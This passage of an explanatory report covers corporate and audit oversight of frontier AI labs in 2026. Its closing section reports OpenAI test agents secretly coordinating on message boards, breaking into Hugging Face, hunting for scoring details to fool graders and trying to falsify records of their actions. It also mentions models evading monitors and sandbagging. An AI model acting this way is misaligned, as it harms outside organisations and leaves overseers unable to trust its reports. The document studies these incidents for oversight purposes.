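Warner asked for unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block, and Cruz objected. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, and its failure does not show how many senators opposed it. Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety, but thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. He was working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that morning that senators might not even manage to introduce a bipartisan bill before the November elections.

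Some politicians in both parties support checks on AI companies. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, cited national security on the same day when he called for compulsory testing of frontier models before release. In July, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House with four co-sponsors from both parties, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill's full title includes independent evaluation.

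Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027, and a spokesperson for Chuck Schumer, their leader in the Senate, has said AI will be a top priority. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen of Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passes, and Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate.

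## What a board can check

Whatever Congress does in 2027, each company's directors can already ask for any document, delay a release and dismiss the chief executive. But they can't use these powers well until they know something is wrong.

### How bad news reaches a board

Most directors have other jobs and learn about the company only through meetings and papers. Under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that informs them of serious risks, and must then attend to the information it provides. Lawyers call this the duty to monitor.

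In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court applied the duty to Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. A shareholder alleged that managers had received repeated warnings of contamination, but that the board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety and that its minutes did not mention the warnings. The court let the lawsuit go ahead.

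The duty is not hard to satisfy, however. A board that sets up a safety committee and reads what it receives has done most of what the law requires, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers. Directors can therefore obey the law and still be misinformed about the company.

| Step | What directors do | Where they depend on the chief executive |
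|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Decide which risks managers must report, and how often | Directors can name only the risks they know about |
| Reports | Read summaries and question whoever presents them | The executive chooses the presenter and can shorten the summary |
| Committees | Ask a few directors to study safety closely | Papers, staff time and access usually come through management |
| Delaying a release | Refuse approval or demand stronger safeguards | Directors must hear of both the release and the problem in time |
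| Dismissing the chief executive | Vote, and appoint a successor | The evidence often lies with the executive's own subordinates |

Directors sometimes get information in other ways, but a board can't rely on that. McCauley reportedly learned of the GPT-4 test in India because an employee stopped her after a board meeting.

### Why the dismissal of 2023 did not last

OpenAI's directors used the strongest of these powers in November 2023, when they removed Sam Altman as chief executive, but their decision lasted only four days. According to the WilmerHale summary published by OpenAI, they believed this would ease management problems and did not expect it to destabilise the company. They did not tell important stakeholders in advance.

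Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed the letter calling for Altman's return and warning that they might leave. Such a threat would normally be weak, because hundreds of people can't all find similar jobs in a weekend, but Microsoft had offered to hire them. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale was unlikely to survive the company's collapse.

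Microsoft had no seat on the board and could not vote the directors out, but it supplied the computers that OpenAI's models ran on. If Altman and the staff had joined Microsoft, it could have continued much of the work, and the directors would have controlled a company with few employees.

The directors could do little about Microsoft's money, but they could have explained themselves better. In their letter, employees complained that the board had supplied no written evidence for its allegations despite many requests. Staff therefore had to decide whether to support a leader they knew when they could not assess the accusation against him. The directors may have had good reasons to say little, since much of their evidence came from Murati, who was now running the company, and a detailed accusation might have led to a libel suit. A fuller explanation might also have failed, because Murati and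 Sutskever, who knew the evidence best, signed the letter.

Keeping their preparations secret from Altman did further damage, because the directors could not consult Microsoft or senior staff, or hear his side, without risking a leak. If they could have got the same facts from company records, they would have had less reason to hurry.

A board that tried this today would probably face more pressure, because OpenAI's employees and investors have far more to lose. The company was recently valued at about $1.4 trillion, roughly sixteen times its valuation in the 2023 share sale.

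### OpenAI's two boards

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The original nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and received about 26% of the company, a stake that KPBS (2025) put at $130 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose the change in return for a list of promises. The most important ones in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) are these:

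- The Foundation's board alone appoints the directors of the business, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the Foundation, has an effective right of approval over the business's actions on safety. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
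- The committee's chair may not sit on the board of the business, but may attend all its meetings.
- Within a year, at least one more director would serve only on the Foundation's board.

Not For Private Gain, a group that had campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring plan, described the result as a substantial improvement on the company's first proposal but still contrary to its charitable mission (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

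Even the attorney general had to trust much of what OpenAI told him. According to the memorandum, he is "expressly and solely relying upon" information and assurances from the company. But he can learn more from senior managers, who must be available to meet his office every quarter, and from Foundation directors, who must be available twice a year. Either side can also take a dispute to court in San Francisco.

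Nine of the eleven people on the OpenAI Foundation's board also sit on the board of the business they oversee. OpenAI has to train these nine every year in their duties to each board, and one of the trainers is the business's own chief compliance officer. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, sees a risk in this overlap because "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

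The two exceptions are Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University who chairs the committee, and Christiano. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Christiano to its board and the committee in September 2026 and made him a non-voting observer on the board of the business. In his statement, Christiano said he was encouraged that the other committee members and the company's leaders took the risks seriously.

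### What the Safety and Security Committee can see

When OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, Altman was one of its four leaders, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). Fortune (2024) observed that his role might attract scrutiny because Leike had just resigned and accused the company of neglecting safety for "shiny products". Altman left the committee that September.

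Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses each model and recommends safeguards. Stokel-Walker explains that the chief executive or someone he designates then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. The committee can overrule that decision.

Kolter testified at the Musk trial that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that nobody had objected. His testimony is sworn and first-hand, so it is good evidence that the committee has some effect. Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that the details are missing, so outsiders can't tell whether the committee found dangers that managers had overlooked or only wanted more time to review the paperwork.

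The memorandum entitles the chair to everything the business's board regularly receives, and to anything else it receives about safety. It does not expressly entitle him to information that managers keep from that board. The committee can get that information by refusing approval until managers answer its questions, as long as its members know what to ask.

The Hugging Face hack is a hard case for any such committee. Not For Private Gain pieced together the events from OpenAI's disclosures and press reports. On 12 May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in separate test environments began communicating through an improvised message board. A team noticed that month but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to one of the tests but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI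 patched it and resumed testing three days later. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

The public does not know whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. If the warnings reached only the technical teams, Altman could have been candid and the committee would still not have learned of them. It would have needed its own person to read the incident logs and ask why agents in separate tests were exchanging messages.

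### The critics' scorecards

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain assessed 20 of OpenAI's promises to the attorneys general. It rated five as kept and another eight as presumably kept, because it found no sign of a breach. It rated three as possibly being broken: to put the mission first in safety decisions, to give the nonprofit enough staff and resources, and to have a majority of independent directors on the board of the business. It rated the other four as partly kept, uncertain or not yet due.

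The group's point about staff matters most for oversight. It found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help the committee, although the Foundation had hired people to make grants. The group also quoted testimony from Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, that the business is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was answering a question about whether the nonprofit had safety researchers, so he may not have been describing its whole role, but he left out the part that the attorneys general had worked hardest to protect.

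The *OpenAI Report Card*, a one-year assessment by other critics, judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It noted that OpenAI appointed Christiano only about six weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. It was harsher about safety, saying that OpenAI had removed the word from its mission and since dismantled safety teams. The first charge is open to dispute, because Not For Private Gain judged that the promise to leave the mission unchanged had been kept. Closing a safety team doesn't prove that its work has stopped, but a director ought to ask who does it now.

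The same critics allege a pattern of self-dealing. They cite a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, in which Altman, Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo own shares, and OpenAI's partnership with Taylor's other company, Sierra. These ties make it harder to count on the directors' independence, though they do not show that anyone improperly influenced a contract. Under the memorandum, the board of the business decides which of its own members are independent.

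OpenAI has answered only some of this criticism. It did not respond when the news organisation CalMatters asked in 2025 how it would protect the Foundation's independence, according to KPBS. After the hack, OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation and that the company would update its safety framework. Its best reply to doubts about the committee's power is Kolter's testimony that managers comply with the committee. The memorandum requires the business to publish a yearly report on its progress towards the mission. That report would be an obvious place to answer the remaining criticism, but OpenAI had not published one by September 2026.

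### Anthropic's trust and Meta's founder

Anthropic, which went public in November 2026, has a different arrangement. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five trustees with no financial interest in the company. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic says that its board picked the first trustees, including Christiano, and that trustees choose their successors.

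The trustees have less reason than most directors to worry about the share price, but they are not entirely separate from the company. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California judge, became a trustee in January 2026 and has since stepped down to take a job at Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this affected his work as a trustee, but a trustee who hopes to join the company has a reason not to annoy its managers.

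The Trust can also lose its majority on the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post by loops (2026), points out that one of the Trust's four seats became vacant in May 2026 and was still empty in October. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. He and two colleagues could have outvoted the Trust's directors on a question such as whether to delay a model.

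According to Anthropic's *S-1*, the prospectus for its share sale, the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

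That seems fair, given what the Trust can see and do. Anthropic must tell the Trust in advance about certain major steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, but does not expect it to intervene in everyday decisions. If the trustees disliked a planned release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule in the prospectus requiring such decisions to go to the board.

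The board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan has useful experience from years of getting medicines through safety reviews, but neither man is an AI researcher like Kolter or Christiano.

The directors' legal duties also differ. Anthropic's directors must balance safety against profit, whereas OpenAI's must ignore profit when they decide about safety. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reports experts' view that Anthropic has wide leeway in measuring whether it benefits society. One of them, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, expects the real test to come when the public benefit "becomes costly".

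Meta's shareholders elect its directors, as at most companies, but Zuckerberg is chairman and chief executive and has long controlled a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the directors | The Foundation's board | The Trust appoints four; shareholders, led by the founders, appoint three | Shareholders, with Zuckerberg holding most of the votes |
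| What the overseers see | The safety committee's chair gets what the board of the business gets | Directors get management's reports; the Trust gets notice of certain major steps | Directors get management's reports |
| What they can stop | The committee can halt a release | The Trust can replace four directors, but has no published power to halt a release | The board can overrule or dismiss Zuckerberg, who can then replace the directors |
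| Main weakness | Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the business | Founders and employees together can overrule the Trust | Nobody can outvote the chief executive |

OpenAI's committee has the clearest formal power to stop a dangerous model, while Anthropic's trustees are better insulated from the company's profits. A board with both advantages would still need to find out what was happening in the lab.

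### What directors need to check an executive's word

A few engineers who worked for the board could repeat a test, read the logs or compare the version the company tested with the one it sells. No frontier developer's board is publicly known to have such staff. OpenAI's Foundation could probably get them, because the memorandum obliges the business to provide the people and technology the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. But borrowed employees would later return to managers who set their pay, so the Foundation would do better to hire its own.

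Directors also need to hear from safety teams directly. OpenAI created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in 2024. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires the largest developers to have an anonymous channel for reports of serious danger or lawbreaking, and to pass the reports to directors at least once a quarter. The law should cover OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. But a tester who merely thinks a review was too short may not want to file a formal complaint. A regular meeting between the head of testing and the safety committee, with no executives in the room, would be a better way to hear such doubts.

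American law already makes directors less dependent on management when they check financial accounts. At a listed company, a committee of independent directors must hire, pay and oversee the outside auditor. The companies that signed the White House accord have promised safety audits and board review, but the audits will help directors much less if the auditors answer to the chief executive. OpenAI's business must have an audit and risk committee of independent directors, though Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that one existed.

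Written approvals would be the easiest check to introduce. For each release, the company would record which version staff had tested, what they found, who objected and who gave permission. Anthropic's 2024 safety framework came close to this. When a model needed a full assessment, executives had to send their decision, the underlying report and any staff feedback to the board and the Trust before going ahead. Anthropic has since rewritten the framework. OpenAI's committee presumably has a record of its two formal requests for delay, but it has not published them.

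Murati testified that she had to ask the general counsel whether a model could really skip its safety review. If OpenAI had required lawyers to put every clearance to skip a review in writing and send the board a copy, she or any director could have looked it up.

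## What an outside audit of safety claims involves

A director who looks up a written clearance still relies on the company's staff to have filed it honestly. An outside checker can compare the file with other evidence, but in many of the outside checks that AI companies advertise, the checkers only test the model and see no files.

Testing a model means measuring what it does. Auditing means comparing a company's practices with a stated standard, such as its own safety framework. Verifying a claim means finding out whether a particular statement is true. Brundage and colleagues use "frontier AI auditing" to mean that outsiders with access to non-public information verify a company's safety claims and also measure its systems and practices against standards.

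The difference matters for what Murati says Altman told her, that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip its safety review. If an outside laboratory had tested that model for a month and found it harmless, the result would have been useful to customers but would not have shown whether the lawyers had cleared it. Someone verifying the claim would have asked the lawyers and read their messages. Someone auditing OpenAI's practices would have asked whether its rules let lawyers exempt a model, and how many other models had skipped the review.

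Tests can give reason for suspicion. If a company reports that its model refuses 99% of dangerous requests and an outsider running the same test on the same version gets 60%, the company should explain the difference. A tester can also prove an executive wrong about what a model can do, but the test does not show what the executive knew.

### What an auditor would examine

An auditor can be right about what they examined and still give a false impression of the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several forms of it. An auditor might examine a company's well-behaved flagship model while staff use a riskier one internally. Engineers might give a model a new tool, or loosen a filter, the week after the audit. A company might guard its public product carefully but store the model's weights where a thief could copy them.

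They therefore want auditors to look at the whole company, including its computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Hardware matters because records of chip use can reveal an undisclosed training run. Governance includes who decides on a release, who writes the documents an auditor reads, and what those people stand to gain. The audits would cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

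An auditor also needs a standard. The paper suggests using the company's own policies, the law and the industry's best practice, but acknowledges that existing laws contain few detailed safety requirements and mostly oblige companies to have some policy. For now, auditors would largely be holding companies to their own promises. That is enough to find out whether leaders told the truth about what their companies do, but a company with an undemanding policy could pass easily.

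Several of the paper's authors work for organisations that could sell or carry out such audits, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have a stake in the idea. They still openly acknowledge that some audits would prove little.

### Four levels of assurance

The public tends to believe that a financial audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell how much an auditor has checked and how much they have taken on trust. Brundage and colleagues stress that their cost estimates are very uncertain.

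| Level | What the auditor can see | What a reader could conclude | What could still be wrong | Time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, used from outside; some internal documents; a few key staff | The auditor found no glaring problem in this system | Staff may not follow the documents, or the company may be hiding something | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 |
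| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of logs; decision records; staff in several departments | The company ran the tests it reported and followed its procedures in the cases examined | Problems in other cases, secret training runs or skilled fraud | Months; $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring over several years | The company's claims are very likely true, and it has no large undisclosed training runs | Somebody may have tampered with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
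| AAL-4, very high | All of this, plus tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections and several separate audit teams | The claims hold even if the company tried hard to cheat | A method of cheating that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

AAL-1 is of little use for checking an executive's statements, because the auditor largely accepts what the company says about itself. It matched the best industry practice when the paper appeared in January 2026, and the paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first examples. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

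At AAL-2, auditors draw their conclusions mainly from evidence they gather themselves. They can catch carelessness, selective reporting of good results, and gaps between policy and practice, but a determined liar might still fool them. According to the paper, AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but only with heavy investment in the methods. AAL-4 borrows from arms control, where each side assumes that the other may cheat, and the paper suggests it might one day help the United States and China check an agreement on AI safety.

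A million dollars is very little for a company worth more than a trillion. Letting strangers read its internal records is a bigger sacrifice.

### How an auditor can keep secrets

Companies considering a merger face a similar problem, since each needs to see the other's books but they may remain competitors if the deal fails. They often use a "clean team", a small group who see the confidential material and take no part in decisions where it would give an unfair advantage. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI. Auditors could work on the company's premises or on laptops it monitors, under contracts that make them liable for leaks. A company could also divide sensitive material among several auditors so that none saw all of it.

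Technical methods are less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried software that lets an evaluator test a model inside a sealed part of a chip, where neither the evaluator nor the company can see the other's secrets. So far this has worked only on small models that no customer uses. The evaluator needs to keep its test questions secret because a company that saw them could train its model to answer them.

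Under the proposal, the board and relevant executives would receive the auditor's full report. The public would get a summary and the auditor's statement that it was fair. If a company refused to hand something over without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

Companies have a much better reason to keep dangerous details or trade secrets confidential than to withhold the date a manager approved a release. Auditors often need such dates to check an executive's claim.

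### Following one claim through an audit

Suppose a company's chief executive says, "Every model passes our safety review before release", and an auditor has to check whether this was true in 2026.

The auditor first has to define the terms in the company's safety claims. AI companies keep many versions of a model at once, including previews for partners and variants trained for a single customer. The auditor decides that "model" covers any version with different weights or safeguards, and that "release" means letting anyone outside the company use it. The company asks to leave out models that only its own staff use. The auditor agrees, but will note the exclusion in the report so that nobody assumes the review covered those models.

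Next, the safety team supplies a list of 57 reviews. The auditor compiles a separate list of releases from system logs and customers' bills, and finds 60. Checking the paperwork for ten reviews on the team's list would not reveal a model that had skipped its review, because that model would not be on the list.

Sampling is a risky way to check a claim about every release. If three of the 60 releases broke the rule, an auditor who examined 15 at random would have a 41% chance of missing all three, and would have to examine 38 to bring that chance below 5%. Looking for a dated approval takes only a few minutes, so the auditor does this for all 60 releases and then chooses 15 for closer study without telling the company in advance which ones.

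For each of the 15, the auditor reads the test report and checks that somebody wrote down the pass mark before seeing the results. Staff could have written a report without running the tests, so the auditor compares it with logs from the computers they would have used, and repeats a few tests to see whether the results are similar. The auditor also compares the digital fingerprints of the version that staff tested and the version that customers received. If the fingerprints differ, engineers changed the model after its review.

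The auditor then interviews the testers without their managers present, asking when they last failed a model and what happened next. If none of the 57 reviews led to a failure or a demand for changes, the models may all have been safe, or the review may be impossible to fail. Early drafts of the test reports could help the auditor tell which.

Three releases were missing from the safety team's list. One restored an older model, which had already passed, after its replacement developed a fault, so the auditor counts it as reviewed. The second was a variant with weaker filters for a large customer, and a senior manager had exempted it by email. The third was a small update that staff forgot to review. The auditor also finds that one of the 57 reviews on the list ended two days after customers had received the model. The company therefore broke its rule three times in 60 releases.

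A vague auditor might now write that the company "has a robust review process". A useful conclusion would be closer to this:

> In 2026 the company made 60 releases to outside users, 57 of which had passed its safety review beforehand. A manager exempted one release, staff overlooked another, and one review ended two days late. In the 15 releases we studied closely, customers received the version that staff had tested. We did not examine models used only by staff, or judge whether the review can detect every serious danger.

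The chief executive's statement was false, although the company followed its rule 95% of the time. Whether it was also dishonest depends on what the chief executive knew, so the auditor would want to know who received the email about the exemption, and when. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct factual errors in the draft and have its objections recorded, but not dictate the conclusion.

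An audit like this would be at about AAL-2. An AAL-1 auditor would have read the review policy and perhaps a few completed forms, and would probably have missed all three exceptions. Even at AAL-2, a company could hide a model, though it would struggle to hide one that customers were using. If the chief executive had said "every model we *use*", the auditor would have needed AAL-3 access to be confident that there were no other models.

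### Which technical problems matter

Tests of AI models are still immature. A test may not measure what its designers intended, and a model that does well in a laboratory may do badly in ordinary use. When testers try to make a model misbehave, their success depends on their skill. These problems weaken claims about models, such as "our model can't help anyone build a weapon". They don't weaken the claim that staff ran a particular test before a particular date. But an executive can mislead people with a true claim about a poor test, so an auditor who confirms that a test took place should also say how much the test proves.

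Models may also recognise that someone is testing them and behave better than they would with customers. Or they may deliberately do badly at a dangerous task to seem less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that models would not be able to scheme well enough to undermine an audit for at least a few months, but that auditors would eventually have to plan for it. In September, OpenAI reported that its Astra model could evade monitors under adversarial conditions.

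This too is mainly a problem for claims about models, since old emails don't change when an auditor reads them. Employees can change their behaviour when they expect an audit, so records from before anyone expected one are especially good evidence of ordinary practice. But if a company let its AI models run the safety tests and write up the results, auditors of its practices would also have to worry about deception by the models.

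Rapid releases affect both kinds of claim. An auditor's finding about a model may be out of date within days if engineers change the model or its safeguards. A finding that 57 of 60 releases in 2026 passed in time will remain true, but it can't show that the next release will pass. Under the paper's proposal, auditors would examine slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, look again after major releases and incidents, and use software to watch for smaller changes. They would state the conditions on which each finding depends, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held.

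A shortage of qualified auditors also affects both kinds of claim. One audit may need experts in AI testing, computer security and biology. Audit firms are much smaller than the companies they would examine, so they may turn down the riskiest systems for fear of lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues propose formal accreditation, training for academics who already have many of the skills, and carefully limited legal protection for auditors who act in good faith. The shortage should be less severe for audits of practices, because accountants and lawyers already know how to trace an approval or interview a reluctant manager.

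Nobody has agreed detailed criteria for auditing safety practices. If the criteria are too loose, companies can look for a lenient auditor, and if they are too rigid, staff will learn to treat them as a checklist, which may be out of date within months. Verifying a single claim mostly avoids this problem, because once both sides have agreed what the claim means, the verifier can check the facts against it. Companies could therefore start having their leaders' most important factual claims verified now, without waiting for the industry to agree on what makes a good safety programme.

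### What the White House accord promises

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 commits its signatories to outside checks of their practices. Its formal title is the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", and it is two pages long. President Trump signed it with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, but OpenAI's signatory was its president, Greg Brockman, rather than Altman. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out four "layers of controls and audits" that each company must have:

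1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do and how they behave, both in training and in use. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team to make sure that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent external "auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended".
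4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all these people and see that the company deals with what they find.

Earlier incidents clearly prompted the clause about hacking. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes that Anthropic had reported four cases of its models getting into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own.

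The third commitment is about practices, so a proper audit could show whether executives had described their controls truthfully. But "operating as intended" is a modest standard, because a filter intended to stop half of all dangerous requests meets it by stopping half. The phrase "auditor or evaluator" may also let a company hire someone who mainly tests models. None of the four commitments, as reported, requires a company to publish what its auditor finds.

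No one can force the companies to comply with the accord, which creates no new regulatory requirements. Duball reported that the White House had announced no way to enforce it. The signatories accepted that it might one day make sense to turn the commitments into law, and said they would carry them out either way. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord "isn't the only thing we will ever do".

The accord originally had no deadlines, but on 3 December the six companies, with SpaceX now listed in place of xAI, met the administration's AI task force and agreed to some. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The promise about the board is weaker. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets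 deadline for external auditor*, the White House said only that the companies "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance.

With these dates, an auditor hired on 31 December may have no minimum standards to check against for another month. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has any findings, since even an AAL-1 audit typically takes several weeks. The directors' first review may therefore have to rely on what managers tell them. As Stan noted, the auditors also have no deadline, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and keep its promise for months without a completed audit.

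### Altman's promise of access

Altman had offered more than this before the accord existed. On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic promised to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees, he said OpenAI would do so too. This access would go far beyond AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues mention similar arrangements at America's nuclear power plants and largest banks, and see embedded auditors as one way to provide the continuous monitoring that AAL-3 requires.

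Employees can come across things they didn't know to ask about, such as an odd message in a discussion channel or a lunchtime remark that a test went badly. An evaluator who has to request each document is unlikely to find such things, and a director is in much the same position.

Ten days after Altman's promise, OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training as well as just before launch. *OpenAI will let outside groups test its models during training* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had named no partners and set no terms of access.

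On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as partners to evaluate the alignment of models, their safeguards and the systems that monitor them. The protocols provide for a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, discussions with employees, a way to settle disputes, and rules on conflicts of interest and publication. Altman said that day that outside opinions on safety work would be "increasingly important and valuable".

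NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of Altman's promise, and found the pilot much more restrictive than "employee level" access. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them, but argued that the pilot did not meet Altman's commitment. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention what Altman had said on 12 September, which Mowshowitz took as a sign that the company was retreating to the accord's weaker promise.

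OpenAI may have good reasons to start cautiously, since it has less control over outsiders than over its own staff, and it calls this a first phase. Altman has not yet kept his word, though it is too early to say he has broken it. A later phase would come much closer to keeping it if the assessors could search OpenAI's internal records themselves and read files that OpenAI had not offered them.

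## What outside investigators found when companies let them in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study what the agents had done, before it set up its embedded assessments. From August to October, Anthropic let METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Both companies also published their own accounts, so readers can see what the outsiders added and what they left unexamined.

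### How the break-in became public

Hugging Face found the intrusion before OpenAI did. It cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the attack on 16 July. In a technical report published on 26 August, OpenAI said it did not notice suspicious activity on its own systems until 19 July. The next day it worked out that its agents were probably responsible and told Hugging Face. It told the public on 21 July.

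In its public notice, OpenAI (2026) promised a technical report. On 29 July it added that the security company CrowdStrike was checking OpenAI's understanding of the attack. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, were assessing how the models had behaved.

OpenAI disclosed more over the following weeks. It reported that the agents had made limited use of four accounts on other outside services. At Black Hat, a security conference, it said that agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and had continued to break into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* argues that revising an account in this way is not a failure, provided that the company dates its corrections and makes them openly. That is reasonable for an attack this complicated, but someone who read only the first notice would not have known how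 early the trouble started.

### Two reports on one attack

OpenAI and METR both published their reports on 26 August. OpenAI's covers May to July and includes much that embarrasses the company. Besides the early warnings of May and June, OpenAI reported that on 5 July its responders found somebody had gained administrator-level control of an internal server. The company took the server offline and made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed two days later.

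According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers during the attack and downloaded four private collections of Hugging Face's code. OpenAI said its own customers' data was unaffected. Journalists focused on the missed chances, as in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and talked in some depth with nine of its researchers. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for data. OpenAI did not pay METR, but it provided about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for the analysis.

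The visits were originally going to end after two days. By then the investigators had about 285 transcripts (records of what an agent did and how it reasoned), which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. When METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back and eventually supplied almost every transcript from agents that had used the main message board, about 1,300 in all.

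METR then tested whether the collection was complete by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. It estimated from this sample that the agents in its collection had written well over 95% of the messages. An auditor who compiles a separate list of releases takes the same precaution, since a company can accidentally leave something out of a file.

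#### What METR added

The investigators also found that about 1,200 agents, each supposed to be working alone, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that people had previously believed one or two agents were involved. OpenAI had traced the attack to two *models*, but a company can run one model as hundreds of agents at once, which may explain some of the confusion.

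The two reports also differ about the agents' motive. OpenAI wrote that the agents were trying to solve their test tasks and thought Hugging Face might hold relevant material, including solutions. METR found that they seemed mainly to want clues about how the test was scored, so that they could fool the automatic scorer. Many already believed, often correctly, that their tasks were impossible. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its targets cannot be hacked in the intended way. METR had not seen OpenAI's report, and OpenAI does discuss cheating elsewhere in it. Still, METR's report would leave a reader more worried about the agents.

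More than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board when the attack began quickly joined in. METR found that they recognised the attack was unethical and outside their task, but went along because they expected it to help the group. At least a fifth of the agents in the collection showed interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% succeeded in small trials. In every case METR saw, they wanted to deceive the scorer rather than a human.

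#### What METR could not determine

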